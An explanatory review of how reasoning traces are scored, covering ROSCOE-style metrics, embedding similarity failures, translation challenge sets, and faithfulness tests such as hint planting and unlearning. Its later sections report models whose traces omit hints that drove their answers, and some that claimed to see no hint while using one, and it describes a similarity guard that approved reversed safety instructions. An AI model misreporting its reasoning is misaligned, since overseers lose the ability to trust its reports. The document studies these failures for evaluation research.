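In *ReScorer* (2024), Mohta, de Silva and colleagues at Amazon tried to make ROSCOE's automatic scores agree with human judgments. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights 14 of the scores and combines them into one number between 0 and 1. The texts were short reasons for classifying a product, such as whether it counts as a cooking thermometer. The researchers gave an early Claude model the correct label and asked it for a reason, so every text justified a classification the model hadn't made.

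Annotators rated 2,962 of these reasons as low, medium or high quality. They rated 2,906 as high, 4 as medium and only 52 as low. To get more bad examples, Mohta and colleagues attached reasons to the wrong products. In the easy mismatches, the reason usually came from a different task altogether. In the hard ones, it came from another product in the same task. Here is the agreement (D) on the test set:

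| Method | Human ratings only | With easy mismatches | With hard mismatches | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.308 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Average of ROSCOE scores | 0.214 | −0.017 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| Best single ROSCOE score | 0.124 | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| LLM judge (Claude 2) | 0.229 | 0.849 | 0.263 | 0.547 |
| ReScorer | −0.111 | 0.962 | 0.293 | 0.620 |

The paper's headline result, 0.620, depends mostly on the mismatches. On the human ratings alone, ReScorer's agreement was negative. Results on those ratings are weak evidence either way, because the test set contains only a fifth of the 52 low-rated reasons, or about ten. Random scores should have agreement near 0 but got −0.308, which shows how far chance can move a result with so few low-rated examples.

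Mohta and colleagues describe ReScorer as 7 per cent better than the LLM judge and 59 per cent better than ROSCOE. These percentages are differences in D multiplied by 100. ReScorer scores 0.62, the LLM judge 0.55 and ROSCOE 0.03. The relative improvements would be about 13 per cent and 1,900 per cent. Neither set of percentages is much use without the baseline scores, because ROSCOE's 0.03 is close to guessing.

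### A gain of 279 per cent

MarODE, a recent metric, uses the opposite convention. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that MarODE raises Somers' D by 235 to 279 per cent over the average of ROSCOE's scores.

MarODE combines three parts with equal weight. The coherence part simulates 256 random walks that hop between the steps of a trace, with a preference for similar steps, and counts how often a hop lands on a neighbouring step. This share is high when each step most resembles the ones next to it. The quality part penalises repeated words, and also tracks a number p that starts at 0.5 and changes according to

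$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \rho \, (S_i - 0.5) \, p \, (1 - p)$$

where $\rho$ sets the speed and $S_i$ comes from an NLI model. $S_i$ is above 0.5 if step i seems to follow from the step before and below 0.5 if it seems to contradict it, so p rises through a consistent trace and falls through an inconsistent one. The evidence part matches each step with the most similar sentence of the supplied evidence and checks whether the two agree.

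For the main test, five models wrote 25,800 traces each about factual claims, mostly political ones. A program then inserted up to six errors in each trace, and the test measured how well each metric ranked traces with fewer errors above those with more. No people rated these traces. On one of the two sets of claims, with one example in the prompt, MarODE reached a D of 0.262 and the ROSCOE average reached 0.069, a gain of 279 per cent. MarODE ranked about 63 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with about 53 per cent for the ROSCOE average. The gain over the best group of ROSCOE scores is between 88 and 130 per cent.

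The other baselines scored just as low. ReCEval scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the same claims, and an LLM judge scored between 0.01 and 0.05. The judge was Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, so its result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The more useful finding may be that ROSCOE's scores fell from nearly perfect on errors its own developers inserted to around 0.1 on errors inserted by others. Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE had been too closely tied to particular edits. They also replaced its encoder and asked for a ranking by number of errors instead of a yes or no, and both changes probably account for some of the drop. Even so, a high score on inserted errors evidently doesn't carry over to errors of another kind, and MarODE's 0.26 might not either.

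For a second test, Nandi and colleagues collected human ratings. Three experts rated 600 traces, 150 from each of four reasoning benchmarks, on consistency, clarity, grounding, whether the verdict follows and overall quality. Any errors in these traces occurred naturally. MarODE's agreement with the experts' ratings was 0.17 on EntailmentBank, 0.34 on ProofWriter (logic puzzles), 0.19 on GSM8K and 0.23 on StrategyQA (general knowledge), compared with −0.01, 0.21, −0.03 and 0.09 for the ROSCOE average. A percentage gain over −0.03 is meaningless. On StrategyQA, the older ReCEval scored higher than MarODE, at 0.26.

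Nandi and colleagues tested MarODE with each of its parts removed in turn. Without the evidence part, the metric uses only the trace, not the claim or the evidence, so it serves as a blind baseline, although it wasn't designed as one. This blind version did better than the full one on one set of claims (0.276 against 0.262, with one example in the prompt) and slightly worse on the other (0.258 against 0.290). Most of what MarODE detects can therefore be found in the trace alone, as with ROSCOE.

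The prompts for the 25,800 traces also gave the model the correct verdict and asked it to write a justification that led there. Unaltered traces received the top quality label, 1.0. This is reasonable for a test of coherence, but it means that to do well, a metric must give its highest scores to well-written arguments for conclusions that the model didn't reach by those arguments.

### Comparing the pattern of an argument

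The Alignment Score, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, does use a reference, but compares how the steps relate to each other instead of comparing their wording. For every pair of steps in a trace, an NLI model gives three probabilities: that one step implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The *entropy* of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

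$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The method collects the entropies for all pairs of steps, divides them by their total so they add up to 1, and does the same for the reference. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 1. The Alignment Score is 100 × (1 − divergence).

Paraphrasing a step should hardly affect this score, which is an advantage over matching words or embeddings. But entropy doesn't show which of the three relations the NLI model chose. The entropy is 0.57 whether the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to implication or to contradiction, with 0.05 for each of the other two relations. A trace that contradicts itself could therefore match a reference whose steps imply each other. The score also doesn't compare subject matter, so a trace about volcanoes could get 100 against a reference about magnets.

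Models wrote the 1,024 reference chains that Wang and colleagues call "human-preferred", and the researchers selected them by hand for correct answers and good structure. They also put reference chains in the prompts as examples, so the score partly measures how well a model copies a style of argument.

As evidence that the score works, they report that it correlates with accuracy on MATH (0.88), GPQA (0.83) and MMLU (0.87). Each correlation rests on only eight models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.88 is roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The correlations are also at the system level, where almost anything that improves as models improve, such as spelling, would correlate with accuracy.

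The results on single traces are weaker. When the researchers sampled several traces per question and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy averaged 0.57 percentage points higher than with a majority vote. A second method used the score only to choose among traces that agreed with the majority vote. This can't change the answer unless votes are tied, yet accuracy was 0.38 points higher than with the vote alone. Differences of about that size evidently arise by chance, so little of the 0.57-point gain can be attributed to the score. For the two strongest models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, choosing by the score gave lower accuracy than a single ordinary trace.

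An LLM judge in this study preferred the traces that the second method chose to those from the plain majority vote more often than the reverse, both for coherence (28.5 per cent against 12.0, with the rest tied) and for readability (45.5 against 22.5). Wang and colleagues chose an LLM to avoid human subjectivity, but without human raters the study can't show agreement with human preferences. It also had no blind baseline. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee that a trace is truthful or accurate.

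### Cheap, repeatable filters

The best argument for these metrics is that the alternatives are slower or more expensive. ROSCOE's annotators would need about 42,000 hours to rate a million traces at two and a half minutes each. Mohta and colleagues estimate that scoring a million reasons costs $225 with ROSCOE and $2,000 with their LLM judge. Those are 2024 figures for short texts. Compact LLM judges have probably narrowed the gap since then, but a small encoder will remain cheaper than a large language model.

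The scores are also repeatable. Mohta and colleagues had to prompt their LLM judge several times for each reason and average the answers. An encoder gives the same text the same score every time if its settings stay fixed. ROSCOE's embedding scores moved by about 0.01 between runs until its developers fixed the random seed.

Scores that are repeatable and take little compute are useful for coarse filtering, where a few mistakes do little harm. ReScorer's 0.96 on easy mismatches shows that such scores can catch a text that belongs to another task entirely, and Repetition-Step can catch a model that repeats itself. For subtler faults, the benefit depends heavily on D. Suppose that 10 per cent of a large set of traces are flawed, that the scores of sound and flawed traces each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that a developer discards the lowest-scoring fifth. With a D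 of 0.32, about the highest ROSCOE reached on GSM8K without a reference, the share of flawed traces among those kept falls from 10 per cent to about 8. With a D of 0.8, which one of its scores reached with a reference, it falls to about 3.

The developer also has to choose a cut-off score. Golovneva and colleagues found that within a single dataset, scores separated damaged from undamaged solutions well, but the score ranges shifted between datasets. For one score, a threshold of about 0.95 would detect repeated steps in EntailmentBank but reject nearly every solution in EQASC, with or without repetition. A filter therefore needs new human ratings for each new kind of task, and probably for each new model it is used on.

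## Errors the scores miss and good reasoning they mark down

Filtering reasoning traces by a similarity score can keep a broken trace because it resembles the reference, or discard a sound one because it doesn't. Measures of agreement such as Somers' D combine both errors into one number. To see them separately, researchers make one known change to a text and check how much the score changes.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

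Translation researchers call a collection of such texts a *challenge set*. It usually pairs each correct translation with a copy that contains one error, forming a *minimal pair*, and a metric passes if it gives the correct version the higher score. ACES, by Amrhein and colleagues, covers 68 kinds of error this way. DEMETR, by Karpinska and colleagues (2022), also uses minimal pairs.

Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, applied the design to plain embeddings. Two translation experts took Greek translations of English sentences and wrote faulty versions with one error each, for 1,850 pairs in 15 categories. Five encoders then computed the cosine between the English sentence and each Greek version. The test used no reference translation. That makes it harder to pass, since a reference identical to the correct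 version would give that version a cosine of 1 automatically. These are the results for some of the categories:

| Error | Average drop in cosine (BGE-M3) | Pairs right, five encoders (%) | Pairs right, COMETKiwi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name | 0.070 | 93–99 | 99 |
| Negation | 0.041 | 90–95 | 99 |
| Swapped roles (who did what to whom) | 0.028 | 69–88 | 99 |
| Changed number | 0.024 | 97–99 | 89 |
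| Changed date or time | 0.023 | 93–100 | 72 |
| Omission | 0.023 | 81–93 | 99 |
| Changed connective between clauses | 0.006 | 48–99 | 93 |
| Wrong pronoun | 0.001 | 40–61 | 89 |

Over the whole set, the encoders preferred the faulty translation in 11 to 19 per cent of pairs, and COMETKiwi, the learned metric, did so in about 6 per cent. The encoders were good at names and numbers but much worse at pronouns, and one did no better than chance on connectives. These weaknesses matter for reasoning, where a lot depends on whether a clause begins with "because" or "although", and on what "it" refers to.

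Even good results on these pairs don't show that cosine can detect an error in a single trace. The two versions in a pair are identical except for the error, so a tiny drop in cosine is enough to pick the right one. With BGE-M3, the most accurate of the five encoders, a wrong number lowered the cosine by only 0.024 on average. Someone scoring a single trace has no corrected copy to compare it with, and harmless differences in wording can change the cosine by much more.

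### A guard that approved everything

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program in an AI agent system that compares each rewritten instruction with the original to check that the meaning has survived, much as a researcher might check a paraphrased trace. The program approves any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it approved all of them, with cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite, with a cosine of 0.9608, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness.

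A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites in the test had cosines from 0.869 to 0.993, nearly the same range as the broken ones. Even when Frias chose the threshold that worked best on the test data itself, balanced accuracy was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones approved.

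Frias reports results for each kind of edit as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen broken one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and Somers' D is twice the AUROC minus 1. For rewrites that weakened "must" to "should", the AUROC was 0.000 on one set of instructions and 0.125 on another, so a weakened rewrite nearly always scored as closer to the original than a faithful one did. For changed quantities, the AUROC was 0.160 and 0.067. For negations and deleted constraints, it was between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

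The cause seems to be that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's examples, natural reversals shared about 72 per cent of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6 per cent. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rate the reversal as more similar to the original than the restatement.

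Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When Frias matched the reversals and paraphrases for word overlap, the two best encoder set-ups separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, though each condition had only ten pairs. But the errors and paraphrases in real traces aren't matched for word overlap, so a plain cosine threshold still can't use this information.

Other work also finds that embedding scores can miss changes in meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence saying that funding "may be available" and one saying that it "may very well be available" have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) compares sentences in which a word was replaced with a synonym to sentences in which it was replaced with a random word, as in police who "treasure than relations" with local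 business. Scores based on the average of a sentence's embeddings barely differed between the two. Developers can train an encoder to detect such edits, but *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that this makes the encoder less useful for general search.

Older results on reasoning are just as poor. Prasad and colleagues inserted errors into the intermediate conclusions of EntailmentBank solutions and scored each solution against the facts supplied with the question. The scores were almost unrelated to whether a conclusion had been negated, with a Somers' D of 0.02 for BERTScore and −0.02 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words.

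### Fluent text about something else

CoDrift, a challenge set by Tan and colleagues in the 2025 WMT exercise, has 3,326 items, including translations that start out faithful and then drift into fluent text with no connection to the source. The drift varies in length and in how close it stays to the topic. According to Lavie and colleagues, reference-free metrics such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

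A reference would help only if the metric penalises extra material. ROUGE-L recall doesn't, so a trace that reproduces the reference and then continues to a different conclusion would still get a perfect score.

Some changes to a text should not affect its score. GAMBIT+ pairs translations that differ only in the gender of someone's occupation, where the source doesn't specify one, so the two versions should get almost the same score. All the metrics tested on it gave them significantly different scores. The average gap was under 4 per cent for some metrics and over 100 per cent for one. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on empty strings and text in the wrong language, and some metrics gave empty strings unexpected scores.

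In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on both harmful and harmless changes to translations. The harmless changes matter because a metric could pass every pair containing an error by marking down anything unfamiliar. They made 1,031 pairs with an error, such as a crow that becomes a pigeon or a duke who becomes a king, and 334 with an acceptable variation, such as adding the Chinese characters after a person's name. All the metrics preferred the original to a version with its words shuffled, but every metric failed on some of the subtler changes. MetricX-24, a learned metric, did best overall.

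### Catching the worst translations

Lavie and colleagues also checked whether metrics can at least detect catastrophic translations, meaning those that a human rater scored below 10 out of 100. In several languages, the main problem was that some systems used the wrong language variety or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic.

A metric gives a number, not a verdict, so the test needed a threshold below which a translation counts as catastrophic. For each rater, the organisers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which here combines the share of flagged translations that really were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic ones that the rater flagged. Finding that threshold takes human ratings, and the organisers describe no separate data for choosing it. Someone who had to fix the threshold in advance would probably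 do somewhat worse than these figures:

| Rater | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 86% | 78% | 98% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 84% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% | 77% | 49% |
| BERTScore | 50% | 51% | 84% | 36% |
| YiSi-1 | 47% | 43% | 79% | 43% |
| COMET-22 | 42% | 30% | 79% | 44% |
| chrF | 17% | 36% | 80% | 41% |
| Source-only baseline | 8% | 18% | 76% | 26% |

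An F1 of 50 per cent for Serbian means, for instance, that if 100 translations were catastrophic and BERTScore flagged 100, only 50 of its flags were right and it missed 50 catastrophic translations. Its 84 per cent for Arabic is probably not far better, because the source-only baseline, which doesn't use the translation, got 76 per cent. Flagging every translation would also get 76 per cent if about 61 per cent of them were catastrophic.

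chrF's 17 per cent for Serbian is odd, since text in Latin letters has almost no characters in common with a Cyrillic reference. Perhaps the raters were often more lenient about the alphabet than chrF was. In Icelandic, meanwhile, both LLM judges agreed with the first rater better than the second rater did, so the human row isn't always a ceiling. For the three languages where the wrong language, dialect or script was the main trouble, though, people noticed it much more reliably than any similarity metric.

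### Two proofs and one reference

A similarity score can also be low because the candidate is right in a different way. Take the claim that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number n, and suppose that the reference is this proof:

> *Reference.* The sum equals n(n+1). One of two neighbouring numbers is even. So the sum is even.

A model might prove it like this instead, where the two terms are $n^2$ and n:

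> *Other route.* If n is even, both terms are even. If n is odd, both terms are odd. So the sum is even.

Both proofs are valid. Another model copies the reference but gets one word wrong:

> *Wrong premise.* The sum equals n(n+1). One of three neighbouring numbers is even. So the sum is even.

The sentences and the conclusion are all still true, so checking the final answer won't reveal the fault. But the argument no longer works, because n(n+1) is a product of only two numbers, and nothing in the trace rules out the even one being the third.

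The overlap scores are easy to compute by hand if n(n+1) counts as one word. Wrong premise and the reference both have 16 words, and 15 of them match. So do 13 of the 15 2-grams, 11 of the 14 3-grams and 9 of the 13 4-grams, which gives

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \left(\frac{15}{16} \times \frac{13}{15} \times \frac{11}{14} \times \frac{9}{13}\right)^{1/4} = 0.82$$

Other route has 21 words, and most of its matches come from the last sentence:

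$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \left(\frac{7}{21} \times \frac{5}{20} \times \frac{3}{19} \times \frac{2}{18}\right)^{1/4} = 0.20$$

ROUGE-L recall divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the reference, which is 16 words. The longest common subsequence is 15 words for Wrong premise and 7 for Other route ("is even so the sum is even"). The table also includes two more damaged copies of the reference, one with its three sentences in reverse order and one without the middle sentence, which is the premise the conclusion depends on.

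| Trace | Sound argument? | BLEU | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong premise | No | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Steps reversed | No | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Premise deleted | No | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Other route | Yes | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Other route, the only sound argument, ranks last on both metrics. An embedding metric would probably score it higher, since the texts are about the same thing. But it would also score Wrong premise higher, because "two" and "three" are a close match for the same reason that two digits are.

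The example is extreme because the traces are short and the two routes share little. The penalty for a different route is smaller in school arithmetic, where correct solutions look more alike.

### Adding references, aligning steps and checking entailment

Adding more references and keeping the best score can help valid proofs that were marked down, but it can never lower a score. With Other route as a second reference, that proof scores 1, but Wrong premise keeps its 0.94. The second reference also raises the scores of flawed copies of that proof. If a trace follows Other route but says "If n is odd, both terms are even", it matches 20 of that reference's 21 words in order, and its recall rises from 0.44 to 0.95.

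A correct proof may also take a third route that neither reference uses. "n² + n is twice the sum of 1 to n, and twice any whole number is even" is a valid proof, but it scores 0.31 against the first reference and 0.29 against the second. Prasad and colleagues note that a reference-based score depends heavily on which solutions the references cover, and He and colleagues add that human-written solutions take a lot of labour to collect. A human reference also isn't always the best text available. *REBEAL* (2026), which tests translation metrics with clean and contaminated references, says in its subtitle that human references are no longer the best translation and that "Metrics Do Not Notice".

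Aligning the steps before scoring them helps detect a deleted premise. ROSCOE's Missing Step, which keeps only the worst match, would show the gap clearly. But it would penalize Other route equally for lacking that premise, even though Other route doesn't need it. Alignment also raises the reversed trace's score. Each of its steps has an identical match in the reference, so the score is perfect unless the metric also checks the order.

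Entailment checks seem more promising, and they need no reference. Both valid proofs could pass, and a good enough checker would reject Wrong premise. On the negated conclusions that BERTScore couldn't detect, ROSCOE's entailment-based scores reached a D of 0.82 and ReCEval's correctness scores reached 0.88. On the errors that Prasad and colleagues call swaps, the best result of any metric was ReCEval's 0.39.

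In Frias's tests, an NLI model separated faithful from broken instructions with an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of texts, but only 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session. The second set was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Frias also tried a formula that took word overlap into account, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.533. Switching to a better encoder didn't help either. A team that had tested the formula only on its own examples would have thought the problem was largely solved.

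### What learned metrics and LLM judges change

Learned metrics miss fewer errors of some kinds. COMETKiwi got 99 per cent of the pairs with swapped roles right, while the encoders got 69 to 88 per cent, probably because it was trained on human ratings and raters penalise such errors heavily. But it was worse than all five encoders on numbers and dates, which a reader of mathematical reasoning would especially want it to catch. A learned metric that uses no reference also should not penalise a trace just for taking a different route, although it may still give an unfamiliar route a lower score.

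LLM judges share that advantage, and the Serbian results suggest that they are better at noticing when a text is wrong in a way the metric's designers hadn't planned for. They are worse at locating the fault. In one task of the 2025 WMT exercise, systems marked the faulty characters in each translation. The best average F1 was 13.5 per cent, from a language model trained on past error annotations. Second human raters averaged 47.5 per cent over the 14 language pairs that had them, so people also often disagree about exactly where an error is.

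Both kinds of mistake also occur when the texts are good. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) scored translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro against a checklist of what each conversation needed, then compared the results with COMETKiwi and three LLM-based metrics. Of the translations in each metric's top quarter, 10 to 12 per cent scored 0.6 or less on the checklist. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62 to 70 per cent scored at least 0.9. The second figure is high partly because most of a strong system's translations will pass the checklist, whatever their rank. The LLM-based metrics used the same judge model as the checklist, so their disagreement with it must come largely from what the model was asked to look for. A judge prompted to rate general quality can miss a specific failure that it would find if the prompt mentioned it.

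A better prompt alone won't fix some failures. Mohta and colleagues' LLM judge did poorly on reasons taken from another product in the same task. They give the example of a vegetable oil that could be for cooking or for the skin. Both kinds of listing use words like "organic", "vegan" and "cold-pressed", so the judge has to work out what the oil is for to tell whether the reason is good. Similarly, a judge will catch the error in Wrong premise only if it can follow the proof well enough to see that "three" is wrong.

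## Why faithfulness needs tests on the model

An ideal judge of proofs would accept both sound arguments that n² + n is even and reject the one about three neighbouring numbers. But it still couldn't tell whether the model that wrote a sound proof had used it to reach its answer, because that information isn't in the text.

### One text, two models

Suppose models A and B write the same trace and answer for the same question. A reaches its answer by working through the trace, while B computes its answer some other way before it starts writing. The trace is therefore faithful for A but not for B.

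Any score computed from the text is a function of the form

$$S(\text{question}, \text{trace}, \text{answer}, \text{reference})$$

and all four inputs are the same for A and B, so the two scores are equal. Whatever threshold a researcher sets, the score passes both traces or fails both, and is wrong about one of them. This holds for BLEU, BERTScore, learned metrics and LLM judges. It would hold even if the reference were a perfect account of what A computed. To escape the argument, a test needs another input that differs between the models, such as their answers to altered prompts or their internal activations.

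Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases much like this one. They made two versions of a model, one with Berlin as the capital of France and one with London. Both answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first. Another question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A normal model answers 2 by counting the grape and the kiwifruit. A model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers 2, but by counting the countertop and the kiwifruit.

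They measure how often a metric gives the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. A score computed only from the question and the explanations would be right exactly half the time if each version of the model were tested in turn, because the explanation it scores higher would be faithful for one version and unfaithful for the other.

The argument rules out a text score that is right in every case, but such a score could still be useful evidence. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's traces are unfaithful, and 30 per cent of the unfaithful traces get a low score but only 10 per cent of the faithful ones do. Then the probability that a low-scoring trace is unfaithful is

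$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.43$$

which is more than double the original 20 per cent. But these percentages would be facts about one model and one kind of question. Another model might word its faithful and unfaithful traces alike, and the scores themselves would give no warning that they had become useless. To find out whether the wording differs, researchers need labels that come from somewhere other than the text.

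### What human ratings can validate

Translation researchers get their labels from bilingual raters, who can check a translation against its source. Readers of a reasoning trace can't check it against the model's computation, so agreement with their ratings can show that a metric measures validity or plausibility, but not faithfulness. More raters wouldn't help, because the traces of A and B look the same to people too.

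Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless collected human labels of faithfulness in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so they use visible signs in the text as a substitute. Two experts labelled over 1,000 traces and judged more than 300 unfaithful. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24 per cent. The experts' agreement ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

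These values are high, but the experts had discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they couldn't resolve. The values show that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but the criteria could still fail to pick out unfaithful traces. About 58 per cent of the unfaithful labels are for "spurious reasoning chains", which are closer to invalid than unfaithful because their steps don't properly connect with the question, the answer or each other.

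The labels are also tied to whether the answer was right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of the traces labelled unfaithful in the released data had wrong answers (52 per cent in an earlier version of the labels). Knowing that an answer was wrong predicted the unfaithful label with an AUROC of 0.696, where 0.5 is chance, and none of the purpose-built metrics tested in the paper did better. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.782 without being given the correct answers. But it scored only 0.679 on traces with wrong answers, which have most of the unfaithful labels, compared with 0.830 on traces with right ones. Like the annotators, it was given only the text and not the computation.

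Checking a trace for consistency has a similar limit. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then steer. It argues formally that a model which acts only through its trace will produce a consistent one. But a consistent trace doesn't show that the model acted through it, because the model can write such a trace and choose its action by another route. The formal argument also assumes that each step sensibly follows from the one before. If a model adds numbers without carrying, and its trace reports exactly that, the trace is faithful but a consistency check would reject it.

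### Cutting the trace short or adding a mistake

In an *intervention test*, researchers change the trace, the prompt or the model and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced two widely used versions in 2023. In *early answering*, they cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, the remaining sentences probably made no difference to the answer.

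In *adding mistakes*, another model puts an error into one sentence of the trace, and the original model continues from there. In the paper's example, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, which makes 7.2 per cent of the population. The altered trace changes the 24 per cent to 20. The model then calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67 per cent, so its answer clearly depended on the trace.

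They ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, whose traces averaged four sentences. The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The middle columns show roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
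| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The model's answers depended little on its trace for easy science questions, but often depended on it in algebra. The LogiQA traces changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its trace without benefiting much from it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, which Lanham and colleagues took as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this holds outside the one family of models that Lanham and colleagues tested. A model that already gets nearly every question right will rarely change its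 answer after reasoning, however faithful its traces are.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because the model keeps the knowledge behind a sentence deleted from the trace and may redo the missing step. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but not that the text fully explains why it answered as it did.

More recent tests try to make the results easier to interpret. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value and uses a program to compute what the answer should then be. The model passes only if it gives that answer, so a random change in the answer doesn't count. A separate placebo edit preserves the meaning and should not change the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, inserts an argument for a different conclusion. To pass, a model must change its stance in the reasoning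 or the answer, and the two must agree.

A test that plants a falsehood can still mislead. In one case, *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an AI agent to start from the premise that humans aren't changing the climate. The agent's final answer was nearly the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97, and the paper concludes that the trace was a post-hoc justification. But an agent that noticed the false premise and reasoned its way back to the truth would also give its original answer. The similarity score is another weakness, since Frias's tests showed that a reversed instruction can score about as high.

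### Planting a hint

Another test changes the prompt instead of the trace. Lanham and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the example questions in the prompt nudged the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its trace gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples.

Researchers now usually ask the model each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as "I think the answer is B". When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Unlike human ratings, this test starts from a known cause of the answer, the hint the researchers added. They don't know the other causes, so the test can reveal an omission but can't show that the rest of the trace is faithful.

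Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, tend to acknowledge hints more often than ordinary models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that found this for QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, though with only one kind of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts worse failures than not mentioning a hint, in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

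Faithfulness rates depend heavily on how one judges whether a trace acknowledged the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A keyword search rated 74.4 per cent of the traces faithful. Adding LLM judges to the keyword search raised this to 82.6 per cent. A judge based on Claude Sonnet, which checked whether the hint was "load-bearing" in the reasoning, rated 69.7 per cent faithful. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between classifiers was 30.6 percentage points.

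The paper compares its figures with an often-quoted 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, from a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers. A newer DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, scored between 89.9 and 97.6 per cent. The increase may reflect real progress, but it is hard to say how much, because the two studies used different classifiers and scores for identical traces have differed by 13 points between classifiers.

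Chance also affects which cases count as influenced. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the traces that switched to it without mentioning the hint. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59 per cent of them. Many of the switches might have happened without the hint, and omitting a hint that had no effect doesn't make a trace unfaithful. Asking several times without the hint would help, as would using hints that point to a wrong answer the model rarely gives.

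### Unlearning a step

Tests on the trace or the prompt leave the model's knowledge intact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model itself:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a trace. The researchers keep only the questions on which the two answers agree.
2. They split the trace into sentences and pick one.
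3. They train a copy of the model to make the content words of that sentence less likely, a procedure called *unlearning*.
4. They ask the copy the same question without a trace.
5. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model. If unlearning any sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

If the model answers by using the fact in a sentence, weakening its knowledge of that fact should affect the answer. The researchers also check that unlearning doesn't damage the model's other abilities. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, between 95 and 99.5 per cent of answers stayed the same on average, and scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

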